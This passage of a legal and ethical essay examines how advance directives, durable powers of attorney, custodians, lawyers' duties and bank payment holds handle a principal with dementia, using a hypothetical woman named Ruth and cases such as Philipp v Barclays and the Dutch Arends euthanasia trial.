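The finding of clear inconsistency is open to doubt. Someone can want resuscitation and still refuse blood. Mrs W had also chosen not to give her children authority over life-sustaining treatment, as someone who had already decided about it might. She accepted blood at three o'clock, which is stronger evidence of inconsistency, but she reversed that decision soon afterwards. Poole said courts should not strain to find inconsistency. But if wavering shows that a decision is no longer fixed, the ordinary confusion of dementia will put many directives at risk for as long as the patient can speak.

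### The American clause against revocation

The 2023 Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act, a model law for US states drafted by the Uniform Law Commission, lets people include a "Ulysses clause" in an advance mental health-care directive. A bill in the Hawaii House of Representatives describes this as an instruction that prevents the person who made the directive from revoking it during a psychiatric or psychological event that the directive specifies. The person therefore needs to describe the event, such as a manic episode, well enough for others to recognise it.

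Delaware was the first state to adopt the Act and Utah the second, according to Medical Futility Blog's *Utah Enacts Revised Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2025). Delaware's version took effect in September 2025 and Utah's in January 2026. Oklahoma has since passed its own Uniform Health Care Decisions Act, as Medical Futility Blog's *Oklahoma Enacts Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2026) reports. States can change a model law when they adopt it, so anyone relying on the clause should check their state's wording.

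The clause suits temporary episodes. If a woman with progressive dementia named dementia as the event, she might never be able to revoke the directive. Such a directive also would not help Ruth with her savings, because it covers only mental health care.

### A Dutch patient who never confirmed her request

In 2016 the Dutch geriatrician Marinou Arends ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with severe dementia. Wijsbek and Nys (2022) describe the case in detail in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, where they call the patient Mrs. Cornel. Euthanasia is a crime in the Netherlands unless the doctor meets several conditions. Among them, the doctor must be satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered, and that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. A written directive can replace a spoken request if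 the patient has become incompetent.

Mrs. Cornel's mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with dementia. After her own diagnosis in 2012, Mrs. Cornel wrote that she wanted euthanasia when she could no longer live at home with her husband but was still fairly conscious. In 2015 she updated the request to ask for euthanasia "when I deem the time is right". The preprinted form she signed included a clause accepting the risk that a doctor would act on the request after she had changed her mind.

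In March 2016 she entered a nursing home against her will. She was calm most mornings but usually anxious, angry and despairing, and at night she banged on doors looking for her husband. She told staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But when Arends asked her on three occasions whether to help her die, she never said yes, and once she replied that this would be going too far.

After observing Mrs. Cornel for a month, Arends consulted two independent doctors, the staff and the family. They agreed that Mrs. Cornel was suffering unbearably and that her situation met the conditions in her directive. On the morning of the euthanasia, Arends didn't tell her what was about to happen and secretly put a sedative in her coffee to stop her from panicking or resisting. Mrs. Cornel was still half awake 45 minutes later, so Arends injected a second dose and then began injecting a drug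 to induce a coma. Mrs. Cornel half rose. Her son-in-law gently laid her back, and Arends injected the rest.

Arends wrote in her report that the patient had physically resisted. She later said the movement could equally have been a shock reaction, and an anaesthetist supported her view that it was a reflex. In 2019 prosecutors charged her with ending a life on request and, alternatively, with murder. She was the first doctor to face trial for allegedly breaking the euthanasia law since it took effect in 2002. A district court in The Hague acquitted her, holding that she did not have to ask an incompetent patient to confirm an earlier request. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in April 2020.

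The courts' reasoning resembles the capacity rule, since nothing Mrs. Cornel said after losing capacity cancelled her written directive. But the courts only permit a doctor to follow such a directive. No Dutch doctor has a duty to perform euthanasia, and Wijsbek and Nys argue that refusing does not violate the patient's autonomy.

Wijsbek and Nys defend the ruling largely because Mrs. Cornel was suffering, so her earlier wish and her present welfare favoured the same decision. They accept that a contented patient with the same directive would present a painful dilemma.

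The phrase "when I deem the time is right" is harder to explain. Wijsbek and Nys suggest that she added it because her geriatrician had told her that patients had to confirm their request, as the Dutch medical association then required. The association had dropped that requirement by the time she died. But even if the old policy prompted the words, they seem to leave the timing to her, and she never said that the time had come.

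The secret sedative is also troubling because, although it may have spared her a frightening death, it made it harder to see whether she objected. An objection can be important evidence of how a patient feels even if it cannot cancel her directive.

### Reaching for food

In the directive that Pope and colleagues wrote for Americans, the maker asks carers to stop giving her food and drink by hand once she reaches a stage of dementia she has described. Vague instructions have failed. Nora Harris, in Oregon, had refused artificial nutrition but had not mentioned spoon-feeding. When her husband asked her care home to stop spoon-feeding her, a court refused, citing a state rule on help with meals. Margot Bentley, a nurse in British Columbia, had asked for "no nourishment or liquids" if she became incurably ill, but did not mention feeding by hand. Her nursing home went on spoon-feeding her for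 years, although her daughters went to court to stop it. According to Medical Futility Blog, carers in Oklahoma may now withhold life-sustaining food and liquids only if the patient's directive specifically says so.

Pope and colleagues deny that a patient revokes a clear directive by opening her mouth for the spoon or reaching for a cup. To revoke a directive, a person has to understand what it is and that she is revoking it, and someone in advanced dementia can understand neither.

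They also deny that she has changed her mind. To change it, she would need a new belief about living into advanced dementia or a new attitude towards it, and thirst is neither. They quote a commentator's remark that by then "you don't have enough mind left to change". They see a conflict between a momentary desire and a considered choice about her whole life, and they give more weight to the choice.

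A critic can accept all of this and still give her the drink. A baby can't revoke a document or reconsider its values, but its thirst is a reason to give it water. The patient's thirst is a reason too, whether or not it cancels her earlier instructions. Pope and colleagues also base the right to stop eating on bodily integrity, the right to decide what others do to one's body. That is a strong argument against force-feeding, but a weaker one against feeding a woman who accepts the spoon. If she opens her mouth only by reflex, the critic's case is weaker, though a carer may be unable to tell whether it is a reflex.

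Pope and colleagues accept that the conflict is morally significant and ask the person making the directive to settle it in advance. She can tell carers to continue withholding all food and drink, or to switch to "minimal comfort feeding", just enough to prevent discomfort from hunger or thirst. They say patients live for weeks or a few months on minimal comfort feeding, but can live for many months or even years if they eat and drink as much as is comfortable.

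Proponents of minimal comfort feeding claim that it avoids the conflict between the earlier and the present self. It removes the cruelty of leaving someone thirsty, but a patient may enjoy custard and want another spoonful after her hunger has gone. Carers following a directive that allows only this feeding would still have to refuse her.

Their legal argument also has a weak point. They say a gesture has no legal effect in most US states because the patient lacks capacity. In states where a patient without capacity can revoke a directive, they recommend adding a Ulysses clause, but she could presumably revoke that clause along with the rest of the directive.

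None of this gives Ruth's agent much reason to ignore her, because she can talk about her rules and say why she wants to change one. Her wish for taxi outings is much closer to a change of mind than a thirsty patient's reach for a cup is.

### Limits on one's own spending

A promise to oneself about money is hard to enforce. If Ruth promises herself to live frugally, only she can hold herself to it, and she can also cancel it. The English rules on advance decisions don't help, because they cover only medical treatment. To bind herself effectively, she needs someone else who can refuse to release the money.

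| Limit | Who can lift it |
|---|---|
| Instruction to an agent, or a cap on bank transfers | Usually Ruth alone, often at once |
| US credit freeze, which blocks most new loans in her name | Ruth alone, within an hour if she asks online or by phone |
| Gambling block at some British banks | Ruth alone, after a delay that is often two or three days |
| GAMSTOP, the British self-exclusion scheme for online gambling | Nobody, until the minimum period she chose has ended |
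| Account that needs two signatures | Usually both signatories together |
| Revocable trust | Ruth, while she has capacity |
| Irrevocable trust | Generally not Ruth alone; trustees, beneficiaries or a court may be able to change it |

Most limits people place on ordinary spending therefore follow the objection rule, sometimes with a delay. A bank is unlikely to assess Ruth's capacity each time she raises her transfer cap. The investigator could talk her through the change by phone before asking for the $18,000.

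A three-day delay would help against him because he depends on urgency. It would be much less useful against the neighbour, who sees Ruth every day and can wait. Requiring a daughter's signature could stop them both, but she could then block the taxis because she disapproves of them, or misuse her position.

An irrevocable trust gives stronger protection because the money would no longer belong to Ruth, so she couldn't send it to the investigator. But she would have to give up control of it while she was well, and might be unable to get it back if she decided at 76 to travel.

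Ruth could avoid the worst of these problems by binding only part of her money. Suppose she had put most of her savings in an account that needed a daughter's signature, and had $1,000 a month paid into another to spend as she liked. She could then spend $400 on taxis without asking anyone. The investigator could still ask for instalments, but even if she gave him everything in the spending account, he would need a year and a half to collect $18,000.

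## What human agents owe a principal who is losing capacity

A daughter who co-signs Ruth's payments, or who holds a power of attorney over her accounts, will eventually get an instruction from Ruth that Ruth would once have opposed. Ordinarily an agent has to obey. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of US law, requires agents to stay within the authority the principal gave them and to comply with her lawful instructions. The daughter may tell Ruth that an instruction is foolish, and may resign if Ruth insists, but she can't secretly do something else with the money.

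An agent has no duty to follow unlawful orders. *Rechtliche Betreuung* (betanet, 2026), a German guide to acting for adults who cannot manage their own affairs, gives the example of Mr Bauer, who wants to hide his large savings from the welfare office. His representative may refuse to help because doing so would be a crime.

### When the principal loses capacity

At common law, an agent's authority ended when the principal lost capacity, on the reasoning that nobody can delegate a power she no longer has. But an agent may not know that the principal has lost capacity, and two English cases dealt with who should pay when the agent carries on.

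In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a man had let a tradesman believe that his wife could buy goods on his account. After he became insane, she kept ordering from the tradesman, who did not know about the illness. The man later recovered and refused to pay. The Court of Appeal held that his insanity had ended his wife's authority, but that he owed the money because he had presented her as his agent. In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), solicitors defended a client in a lawsuit without knowing that he had become insane. The court made them pay the other side's costs because they had claimed an authority they no longer had. Both decisions protected the outsider, at the expense of the principal in the first case and the agents in the second. CLIC's *Agency*, a legal guide from Hong Kong, still presents both as the law there.

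The rule is hard on agents when the principal has dementia, because no one can say exactly when she lost capacity. Later law is less strict. Under the Restatement, authority ends only when the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the principal to lack capacity. In *Blankley* (2015), the English Court of Appeal held that a client's loss of capacity did not automatically end her contract with her solicitors.

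The rule also deprives principals of their agents when they most need them. A durable power of attorney solves this by surviving the loss of capacity. Parliament introduced such powers in England in 1985. But these powers also created a new difficulty, because the daughter keeps her authority while Ruth, who may no longer be able to decide, still tells her what to do.

### A contrary order to a durable agent

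Suppose one of Ruth's daughters holds a durable power of attorney over Ruth's money and thinks the taxi outings are a waste. Ruth orders her to pay for them. If Ruth has capacity for that decision, the daughter must obey, because a power of attorney lets an agent act for the principal without taking away the principal's right to decide. If Ruth lacks capacity, whether the daughter must obey depends on where Ruth lives.

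German law comes closest to treating the order as void. Under sections 104 and 105 of the Civil Code, a declaration has no legal effect if a lasting mental illness prevents the person from exercising free will. A contract Ruth signed in that state would generally be void. But even a void order shows what she wants, and German law gives her wishes a good deal of weight in other ways.

In England, the principal's order is evidence of her best interests and can be strong enough to decide the matter. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B* (2015), a 73-year-old man who lacked capacity was likely to die unless doctors amputated his infected foot. The judge refused to allow the operation, largely because the man opposed it so firmly. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law that many US states have adopted, requires agents to follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as they know them,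 and otherwise to act in her best interest.

California comes closest to making the order binding. Section 4234 of its Probate Code requires an agent, as far as reasonably practicable, to obtain and follow the principal's instructions. The agent may disobey them with a court's approval, and the section makes no express exception for a principal who has lost capacity. Under a separate section, a health care agent has no authority to make a medical decision that the principal objects to.

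Treating the order as evidence seems the best answer for most purposes. If the order were void, the daughter could ignore Ruth altogether, while the durable power would protect Ruth from very little if she had to obey every order. A clear advantage of California's approach is that an agent who wants to disobey has to persuade somebody else. Few daughters would go to court over a taxi fare, so Ruth would probably get her outings. But if an agent needed approval to refuse an $18,000 payment, the approval might come too late unless she could delay the payment while she waited. A bank that received the same order would have its own duties.

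### Dismissing the agent

If her daughter refuses a request, Ruth might dismiss her as agent. A rule that always lets Ruth do this has the same weakness as the objection rule for directives, but a rule that requires capacity to dismiss an agent may leave her with one who is stealing from her.

In England, a principal needs capacity to dismiss her attorney. When she lacks it, the Court of Protection can revoke the power for her if the attorney has exceeded his authority or acted against her best interests. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act also appears to require capacity, because it lets a principal have a court case about her agent dismissed unless she lacks the capacity to revoke his authority. In Illinois, by contrast, a principal can dismiss a health care agent whatever her mental condition, although she may choose in advance to delay any dismissal by 30 days. The delay gives others time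 to find out why she wants a new agent.

When a court appoints a custodian to manage an adult's legal affairs, German law distinguishes between an objection to a particular candidate and an objection to having any custodian at all, a distinction other countries could usefully copy. The court must accept the first kind of objection but not the second, as Deinert's *Synopse BGB* shows by setting the old and new statutes side by side. The court must also appoint the person the adult asks for, if that person is suitable. Ruth could therefore keep her elder daughter out of the post without proving that she had capacity.

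Ruth would have less control over a daughter to whom she had already given a power of attorney. If Ruth was too ill to exercise her rights against that daughter, and there were concrete signs that the daughter was ignoring her wishes, the court would appoint a monitoring custodian. The court can suspend the power if the daughter is ignoring those wishes and thereby putting Ruth or her property in serious and urgent danger. A custodian may revoke the power permanently only with the court's approval, and only if keeping it would probably cause serious harm that nothing milder would prevent.

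A principal who dismisses an agent often appoints another at the same time, and the replacement may be the real danger. *Matter of Viris W. (Rosalind W.)* (Appellate Division, Second Department, 2026) shows how much can happen before a court undoes an appointment. In August 2019, a woman with dementia in Brooklyn signed a document giving her son authority over her real estate. Thirteen days later, he transferred a property she owned to one of her grandsons, who mortgaged it. A court appointed a guardian in 2021 and revoked the son's authority in 2022, and the appeal court upheld the revocation in February 2026.

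New York courts presume that people are competent to sign such documents. But if there is medical evidence of mental illness or defect, whoever defends the document must prove capacity by clear and convincing evidence. In this case, the woman's neurologist had diagnosed dementia in 2017 and testified that she was unlikely to have improved by 2019. That was enough, because the grandson could not rebut it. The rule makes it easier to undo a document that an exploiter has obtained. But it also gives a diagnosis a lot of weight in deciding whether someone could make one decision on one day, and Ruth might find it just as hard to defend a sensible choice of a new agent.

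A principal who cannot dismiss her agent alone may be able to get a lawyer's help. The American Bar Association's current model rule on clients with cognitive difficulties allows a lawyer to represent a principal who wants to challenge her agent or end the agent's appointment. The lawyer must take direction from her and argue for what she wants.

### The German rule for custodians

Until the end of 2022, a German custodian had to serve the person's welfare. *Auszug aus dem Bürgerlichen Gesetzbuch BGB* reproduces the old section 1901, under which a custodian followed the person's wishes only so far as they did not conflict with that welfare. The government's draft of the reform, presented to the Bundestag, made the priority of wishes the central standard, in order to anchor Article 12 of the UN disability convention more clearly in German law. The new rule is in section 1821 of the Civil Code.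 A custodian has to work through these steps:

- find out what the person wants, follow it, and help her carry it out;
- give wishes from before the appointment the same force, unless she recognisably no longer holds to them;
- refuse a wish that would seriously endanger her or her property, if illness or disability prevents her from recognising the danger or acting on that recognition;
- where such a danger exists, or nobody can establish her wishes, work out her presumed will from concrete evidence, such as earlier statements and religious or moral convictions.

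A custodian may also decline a wish that he can't reasonably be expected to carry out, as in Mr Bauer's case. Relatives and other people the impaired person trusts should have a chance to comment on her presumed will.

betanet's examples show how far the duty goes. Mr Maier's custodian must make it possible for him to smoke, although smoking harms his health and his finances. Ms Wang has bipolar disorder, and her custodian must stop her from spending all her money on cars during a manic episode. Mr Meier always opposed vaccination and would have refused it even at a high risk of death. If he develops dementia, his custodian must refuse it for him and cannot appeal to his objective welfare.

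Mr Meier's case is easier than it looks because he has not asked for the vaccine. If he had dementia and asked for it, his request might show that he no longer held his old objection, and the custodian would then have to follow the request. His lifelong opposition would matter again only if nobody could tell what he wanted, or if being vaccinated put him in serious danger. Section 1821 therefore gives earlier wishes much less authority than Dworkin does, but it still ranks them above anyone else's idea of what would be good for the person.

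The exception for danger applies only when illness or disability is the reason the person can't see the danger. The woman in Rhode Island could not see hers because a practised liar had deceived her. If Ruth's dementia is mild, a custodian who refuses to pay the investigator has to link her belief in the investigator to her illness, perhaps by showing that she cannot remember a warning. Otherwise the custodian would have to argue that paying a fraudster would not fulfil her wish to help the police.

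### The American ladder for lawyers

Lawyers usually advise clients rather than manage their affairs, so their duty to a client losing capacity takes a different form. On 9 February 2026, the American Bar Association replaced Model Rule 1.14, its guidance on such clients (American Bar Association, *2026 Midyear Meeting Daily Journal*, 2026). Stanley (2026) sets out the new wording in *Proposed Amendments to Michigan Rule of Professional Conduct 1.14 and Its Comments*.

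Under paragraph (a), the lawyer must keep an ordinary relationship with the client as far as reasonably possible. That includes pursuing the goals she sets, keeping her informed and giving her candid advice. The rule applies to clients with "decision-making limitations", meaning substantial difficulty in understanding or evaluating information, or in making or communicating decisions, even with suitable support. A lawyer who finds Ruth confused should therefore start by making it easier for her to understand and decide, for instance by meeting her at home in the morning and using plain language.

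Paragraph (b) allows protective action only if the lawyer reasonably believes that the client:

- has decision-making limitations;
- risks substantial physical, financial or other harm unless someone acts;
- cannot adequately act in her own interest to address that risk.

The official comments to the rule suggest steps the lawyer might then take, such as consulting relatives, allowing a period for reconsideration, arranging a durable power of attorney, or contacting an agency that protects adults. Asking a court to appoint a guardian is generally a last resort. The lawyer must tell the client about any protective action. If someone else has asked a court to appoint a guardian and the client objects, her lawyer may not argue for the appointment.

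Under paragraph (c), the lawyer may reveal confidential information when taking protective action, but only as far as the lawyer reasonably believes necessary to protect the client's interests. The comments advise the lawyer to check first whether the person consulted is likely to act against the client. *Maryland's Major Rethinking of Model Rule 1.14* gives the example of Mr Jones, who has made two large transfers in a romance scam. His lawyer thinks he needs a guardian and wants to tell his son. The article concludes that the old rule did not make clear whether this would be right. The new rule gives the lawyer better questions to ask, but the lawyer still has to judge whether the son will help his father or try to take over his money.

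Observers disagree about how much the amendments to Model Rule 1.14 changed. The legal ethics blog post *ABA approves amendments to Model Rule 1.14* (2026) finds the analysis essentially the same as before, with more detail in the comments. *ABA Adopts Groundbreaking Amendments to Model Rule 1.14* (2026), published by CPR, which campaigns for disabled people's legal rights, welcomes the recognition of supported decision-making and the warning against unnecessary guardianship. The core duties are much the same. The change most likely to affect practice is that the rule itself no longer gives guardianship as an example of protective action. Some lawyers had read that example as a recommendation.

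The model rule binds lawyers only in states that adopt it. Bloomberg Government's *ABA, State Bars Urging Attorneys to Pivot From Guardianships* reports that Michigan's version still needed approval from the state's Supreme Court. The Nebraska Judicial Branch was still publishing the older wording in July 2026.

### Ruth's taxi outings under both rules

If Ruth asks a German custodian to pay for her outings, or asks an American lawyer to arrange a $400 monthly payment to a taxi firm, the result depends mainly on how much money she has and what she understands about it.

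| Ruth's situation | Custodian under section 1821 | Lawyer under Model Rule 1.14 |
|---|---|---|
| She has $300,000 in savings | Pays for the outings | Follows her instruction and keeps it confidential |
| She has $10,000, which she may need for care, and understands that the outings would use it up in 25 months | Pays, because she recognises the danger and can act on that recognition | Advises her candidly, then follows her instruction |
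| She has $10,000, which she may need for care, and dementia prevents her from seeing that it will run out | Works out her presumed will and may cut back the outings | May take the mildest step that would protect her, such as a pause or cheaper transport |

If Ruth has $300,000, her instruction to live frugally makes no difference to the custodian. She wrote it before the appointment, so it would count if she still held to it, but asking for a taxi every week is a fairly clear sign that she doesn't, at least for trips to the coast. The lawyer has more reason to consider the instruction, because one factor in assessing decision-making limitations is whether a decision fits the client's known long-term commitments and values. Ruth's new spending might therefore support a finding that she has limitations. But without a risk of substantial harm, that finding would not allow the lawyer to stop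 the payment or tell her daughters about it.

Ruth's thrift matters more once the money is short and she can't understand that it is. The custodian then has to ask what she would have wanted, and her written instruction is part of the evidence. The instruction doesn't require him to stop the outings altogether. If she had also always wanted to stay in her own home, he might pay for half as many outings, which would make the $10,000 last 50 months if she spent it on nothing else.

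At that point, Section 1821 forbids the custodian to follow the dangerous wish, whereas Model Rule 1.14 only permits the lawyer to take protective action. A custodian who kept paying until Ruth's savings were gone would have failed in his duty, but a lawyer who only kept advising her would not have broken paragraph (b), even if Ruth ran out of money. This difference fits their roles, since the custodian can act on Ruth's behalf, while the lawyer may know only part of her finances.

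### Who decides that she cannot decide

A finding of incapacity usually increases the agent's power. Before the finding, Ruth can overrule or dismiss her daughter. Afterwards, in most of these systems, Ruth's orders become evidence for her daughter to weigh, and a court has to approve any dismissal. A daughter who says "Mum can't make this decision" may be right, but she also has a conflict of interest, because she may inherit the money Ruth doesn't spend on taxis.

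An attorney who wants a large gift from Ruth, by contrast, would prefer her to have capacity, because he can then claim that she chose to give it. *Mental Capacity Report* (Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole et al., 2026) describes a similar conflict of interest among appointees, who manage British welfare benefits for people unable to do so. Someone with capacity can agree to pay an appointee. If she lacks it, the appointee may try to justify a fee as a reasonable price for a necessary service. He then decides whether to charge, sets the amount and pays himself from her money, and the report finds no official guidance on managing the conflict. The limits are clearer for an attorney under a lasting power, who can take a salary only if the document provides for one. In *Re DP* (2014), an English judge found that an attorney had exceeded his authority by awarding himself a salary when the donor had left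 that part of the form blank.

Several checks make it harder for agents to reach self-serving findings. Under the presumption of capacity, an agent who wants to overrule Ruth must first show that she lacks capacity. A German court cannot appoint a custodian against a person's free will, and generally may not appoint anyone with close ties to an organisation that provides the person's care. Professional custodians must report to the court on the person's wishes and on what they have done. The comments to Model Rule 1.14 advise lawyers to give clients a chance to talk in private, and not to rely on a medical diagnosis alone. A doctor may have assessed Ruth when she was better or worse than she is now, or to answer a different question.

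Lawyers also face a financial risk if they are too quick to take over. CNA's *Autonomy, Accommodation, and Avoidable Liability*, an insurer's guide, mentions lawsuits against lawyers who started guardianship proceedings without adequate justification. It advises lawyers to record the support they tried and the alternatives they considered. These records are useful even when nobody sues, because another person can check them. A reviewer can test a note that on three separate mornings Ruth could not say what a trip cost, even with the receipts in front of her, but not a note that says only that she "lacks capacity."

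Most of these checks depend on someone noticing a problem and complaining. German courts need concrete signs of trouble before they appoint a monitoring custodian, and Ruth may be unable to supply any if her daughter handles her post. While still well, she could reduce this risk by requiring an independent professional to confirm any loss of capacity and by naming a second person who could inspect the accounts. Neither should stand to inherit from her. A dispute over the taxis hardly justifies a formal assessment, so for small sums she could state that her wishes at the time prevail.

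## Payments to a suspected scammer

Ruth or her agent will usually need a bank or a broker to send $18,000 to the "investigator". A clerk there may quickly suspect fraud, but the money is Ruth's, and a bank normally has to pay when its customer tells it to.

### The duty to pay

The leading English decision is the UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023). In February 2018, a man telephoned Dr Robin Philipp and claimed to be investigating a fraud for the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms. He persuaded Dr Philipp and his wife Fiona that they had to move their savings to "safe accounts" and should not cooperate with the police. On 5 March, a police officer visited and warned them that she believed someone was defrauding them. The same day, Dr Philipp had £950,000 moved into his wife's account at Barclays.

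On 10 and 13 March, the couple went to a branch, where Mrs Philipp ordered payments of £400,000 and £300,000 to companies in the United Arab Emirates. Barclays telephoned her before making each payment, and she confirmed it. On 16 March the police alerted the bank, which froze her account. Three days later she came back to send another £250,000. The couple accepted that they had been defrauded only after a third police visit, on 26 March. By then they had lost most of their life savings.

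Mrs Philipp argued that Barclays should have refused her orders because it had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was defrauding her. All five judges rejected this. Lord Leggatt held that when a customer has the money and gives a clear order, the bank must carry it out promptly, however unwise it seems. A bank must make inquiries if it has reasonable grounds to think that someone acting for the customer is defrauding her, because she may not have authorised the payment. That duty did not apply to Mrs Philipp's payments because she had authorised them herself. But if one of Ruth's daughters used a power of attorney to pay herself, the bank might have to check with Ruth.

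Her lawyers replied that she had never really intended to pay criminals. Lord Leggatt answered that a person who is deceived into doing something still intends to do it. The deception gives her a claim against the fraudster, but not against a bank that took no part in the fraud. He thought Parliament and regulators, not judges, should decide whether banks ought to reimburse victims.

He did allow that banks may sometimes pause a payment. If the police tell a bank something that the customer doesn't know, the bank may be right to tell her and ask whether she still wants to pay. The size and destination of a payment don't justify this, because the customer already knows them. Barclays's contract also let it decline payments it reasonably connected with fraud, and the court held that this entitled it to block the third payment. Without that term, Mrs Philipp might have been able to sue the bank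 for any loss its refusal caused her. The term didn't require Barclays to refuse payments.

One part of her claim survived. She reported the fraud on 27 March, but Barclays did not try to recall the money until 31 May. The court allowed her to argue that this delay had deprived her of a chance of getting some of it back, although it thought the chance was slim.

### A customer who may lack capacity

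Lord Leggatt treated incapacity differently from deception. If a bank has reasonable grounds to believe that a customer lacks the capacity to manage her financial affairs, it may have to wait until it can make further inquiries, because her order may not be valid.

The law could therefore protect Ruth more because she has dementia than because her caller is a criminal. This is consistent, since a deceived person keeps her capacity, but it is awkward for anyone trying to protect her. A clerk seldom knows about a diagnosis. He may see only an anxious 81-year-old woman who wants to move a lot of money, and a healthy victim would look the same. He would have better grounds for concern if Ruth asked the same question three times or had forgotten the payment she made that morning.

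Lord Leggatt discussed this point in one paragraph and did not need it to decide the case. He did not say how strong the grounds must be or how long the bank may wait. If the bank's inquiries show that Ruth can make the decision, the ordinary duty to pay applies again.

### Alerts, warnings and questions

A bank usually notices a suspicious payment because it doesn't fit the customer's habits. The customer has no say at this point and may not know that anything has happened. Once software has raised an alert, the bank has a record of its suspicion. The American lawyers Gilfix and Gicqueau argue in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk* that documented alerts may affect later claims about what a bank knew before it released the money. That gives banks a reason to act on alerts, but also some reason to set their software to produce fewer.

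The bank may then warn the customer, who can normally still go ahead with the payment. A field experiment by Susanne Scheibe and colleagues (2014) tested warnings on past victims of telemarketing fraud. Some were warned about one scam and others about a different one. Two or four weeks later, a researcher with telemarketing experience phoned them and pitched the first scam. Both warnings made people less likely to clearly accept the offer. People who had been warned about the same scam were more likely to refuse outright, but their warning lost some of its effect over time.

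Those warnings reached people before the mock scammer did. A bank's warning often comes after the scammer has spent days coaching the victim and has told them not to trust the bank. The warning's effect also fades within weeks for most people, and Ruth may forget it by the next morning.

The bank's next step is to ask what the payment is for. The customer can refuse to answer, or lie. Dr Philipp told the cashier that he had dealt with one of the companies before. He and his wife later told the fraud department that they would lose a contract unless the bank paid that day.

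Asking for something the scammer has not prepared works better. The Rhode Island woman's cover story failed when her adviser said his firm could not approve the transfer without more information about the property. At her bank, the teller quietly messaged the branch manager, who had known the woman for years and took her into an office to talk. But WUSF also reports that nobody saw any danger signs when another older woman withdrew $9,000, supposedly for a kitchen renovation, and the money went to a scammer. The sum was smaller and the story more ordinary. A clerk who asked everyone for a builder's estimate might have caught it, but would also have annoyed many customers paying for real renovations.

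### Holds in the United States and Britain

A hold is a temporary delay of a transaction while someone checks it. In the United States, the best-known rule on holds is Rule 2165 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for brokerage firms under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) describes the current version, which lets a firm hold a payment or a securities trade if it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting, or trying to exploit, a customer aged 65 or over. The rule also covers younger adults if the firm reasonably believes an impairment prevents them from protecting their own interests.

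The hold can last 15 business days, or up to 25 if the firm's own review supports its suspicion. Since an amendment took effect in March 2022, a firm that has reported the matter to a state authority or a court can add another 30, for a total of 55 (JD Supra, 2022). A state agency can ask for a longer hold. Within two business days of starting the hold, the firm must notify the people authorised to use the account, except anyone it suspects. Ruth can therefore insist on knowing about the hold and the reason for it, and can complain to a regulator or go to court, but she can't end the hold just by repeating her order.

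On 13 August 2026, FINRA asked the Commission to approve a longer limit of 145 business days, about seven months (FINRA, 2026). A new Rule 2166 would also allow a hold of up to 10 business days if a firm reasonably believes that a customer of any age is a victim of fraud. FINRA had suggested five days in January. Firms and advocacy groups wanted more time to investigate, reach the customer and perhaps meet in person, according to *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (Almazora, 2026). These changes were still a proposal in September 2026.

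FINRA's rules don't cover ordinary banks, but about half of US states have laws that let financial institutions refuse suspicious transactions or hold them while someone investigates. In Texas, a bank's hold on a vulnerable adult's transaction lasts 10 business days, and an investigating agency can ask for up to 30 more.

Britain changed its rules after *Philipp*. Since 30 October 2024, regulations have let a bank delay a payment until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order. By the end of the first business day after the order, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It must also need the extra time to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police. It must normally tell the customer why it is waiting and what she can do to help it decide, and it must cover any interest or charges she incurs because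 of the delay.

A four-day delay might have been too short to protect the Philipps. Mrs Philipp ordered her third payment on a Monday, so the delay would have ended that Friday, but the couple did not stop believing the fraudster until the following Monday. A hold of 10 business days would have lasted long enough. However, a police officer's third visit changed their minds, and time alone might not have done so.

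### Trusted contacts

During a hold, a firm can speak to a trusted contact, someone the customer named in advance. FINRA requires brokerage firms to make reasonable efforts to get a name from each individual customer who opens an account, but the customer can decline to give one. The firm can ask the contact for information and help, but the contact can't trade, move money or overrule the customer.

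In a 2024 survey cited by FINRA, 42% of investors said they had named a trusted contact and 53% said they had not. Of those who had not, 49% were willing to name one. If they all did, about 68% of investors would have a trusted contact. FINRA's August proposal would let firms use the term "emergency contact", which customers may find more familiar, and apply one choice to all of a customer's accounts.

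A daughter can tell the bank in one call that the family isn't buying a house, which a clerk might need days to establish. But she also learns from the call that her mother nearly lost a fortune. The Rhode Island woman was so ashamed that she hadn't even told her family how close she came to losing the money. Ruth might prefer to name an old friend who will keep the matter private and has no claim on her savings. She should also review the choice from time to time, because a neighbour who seemed ideal when she was 76 may be the person the bank is worried about when she is 81. Rule 2165 doesn't require the firm to notify a contact it suspects of exploiting her.

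The firm can also report the case to the authorities. The Senior Safe Act of 2018 protects financial firms from liability for reporting suspected exploitation. The authorities have more power to investigate, but they are often slow. According to Almazora, the National Adult Protective Services Association told FINRA that investigations of financial exploitation can take more than a year. An investigation could therefore outlast even the proposed limit of 145 business days.

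### When the victim still insists

When a hold ends, the bank either makes the payment or refuses it under its contract. One firm's refusal does little to stop a victim who is determined to pay. The victim can try another firm, as the Rhode Island woman did when she went from her broker to her bank, or withdraw cash in small amounts.

Singapore's Protection from Scams Act 2025, in force since 1 July 2025, lets the police issue a restriction order to banks when the police consider this necessary to protect someone who is likely to send money to a scammer, or to withdraw cash or borrow money for one. An order can stop transfers, cash machine withdrawals, credit and transactions at a bank counter. The police consider factors such as whether the victim has already paid the scammer and is still in touch with him (The Star, *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection*, 2025). The government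 introduced the law for people who keep denying the scam despite the evidence (The Star, *Tough love to protect scam victims*, 2024).

According to The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams*, each order lasts 30 days and the police can renew it up to five times, for a maximum of 180 days. The victim can appeal to the Commissioner of Police and apply to withdraw money for living expenses, but she can't lift the order by showing that she understands the warning and rejects it.

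| Rule | What allows the delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 2165 | Reasonable belief that someone is exploiting a customer aged 65 or over, or a younger adult whose impairment leaves her unable to protect herself | 55 business days, or longer at a state agency's request |
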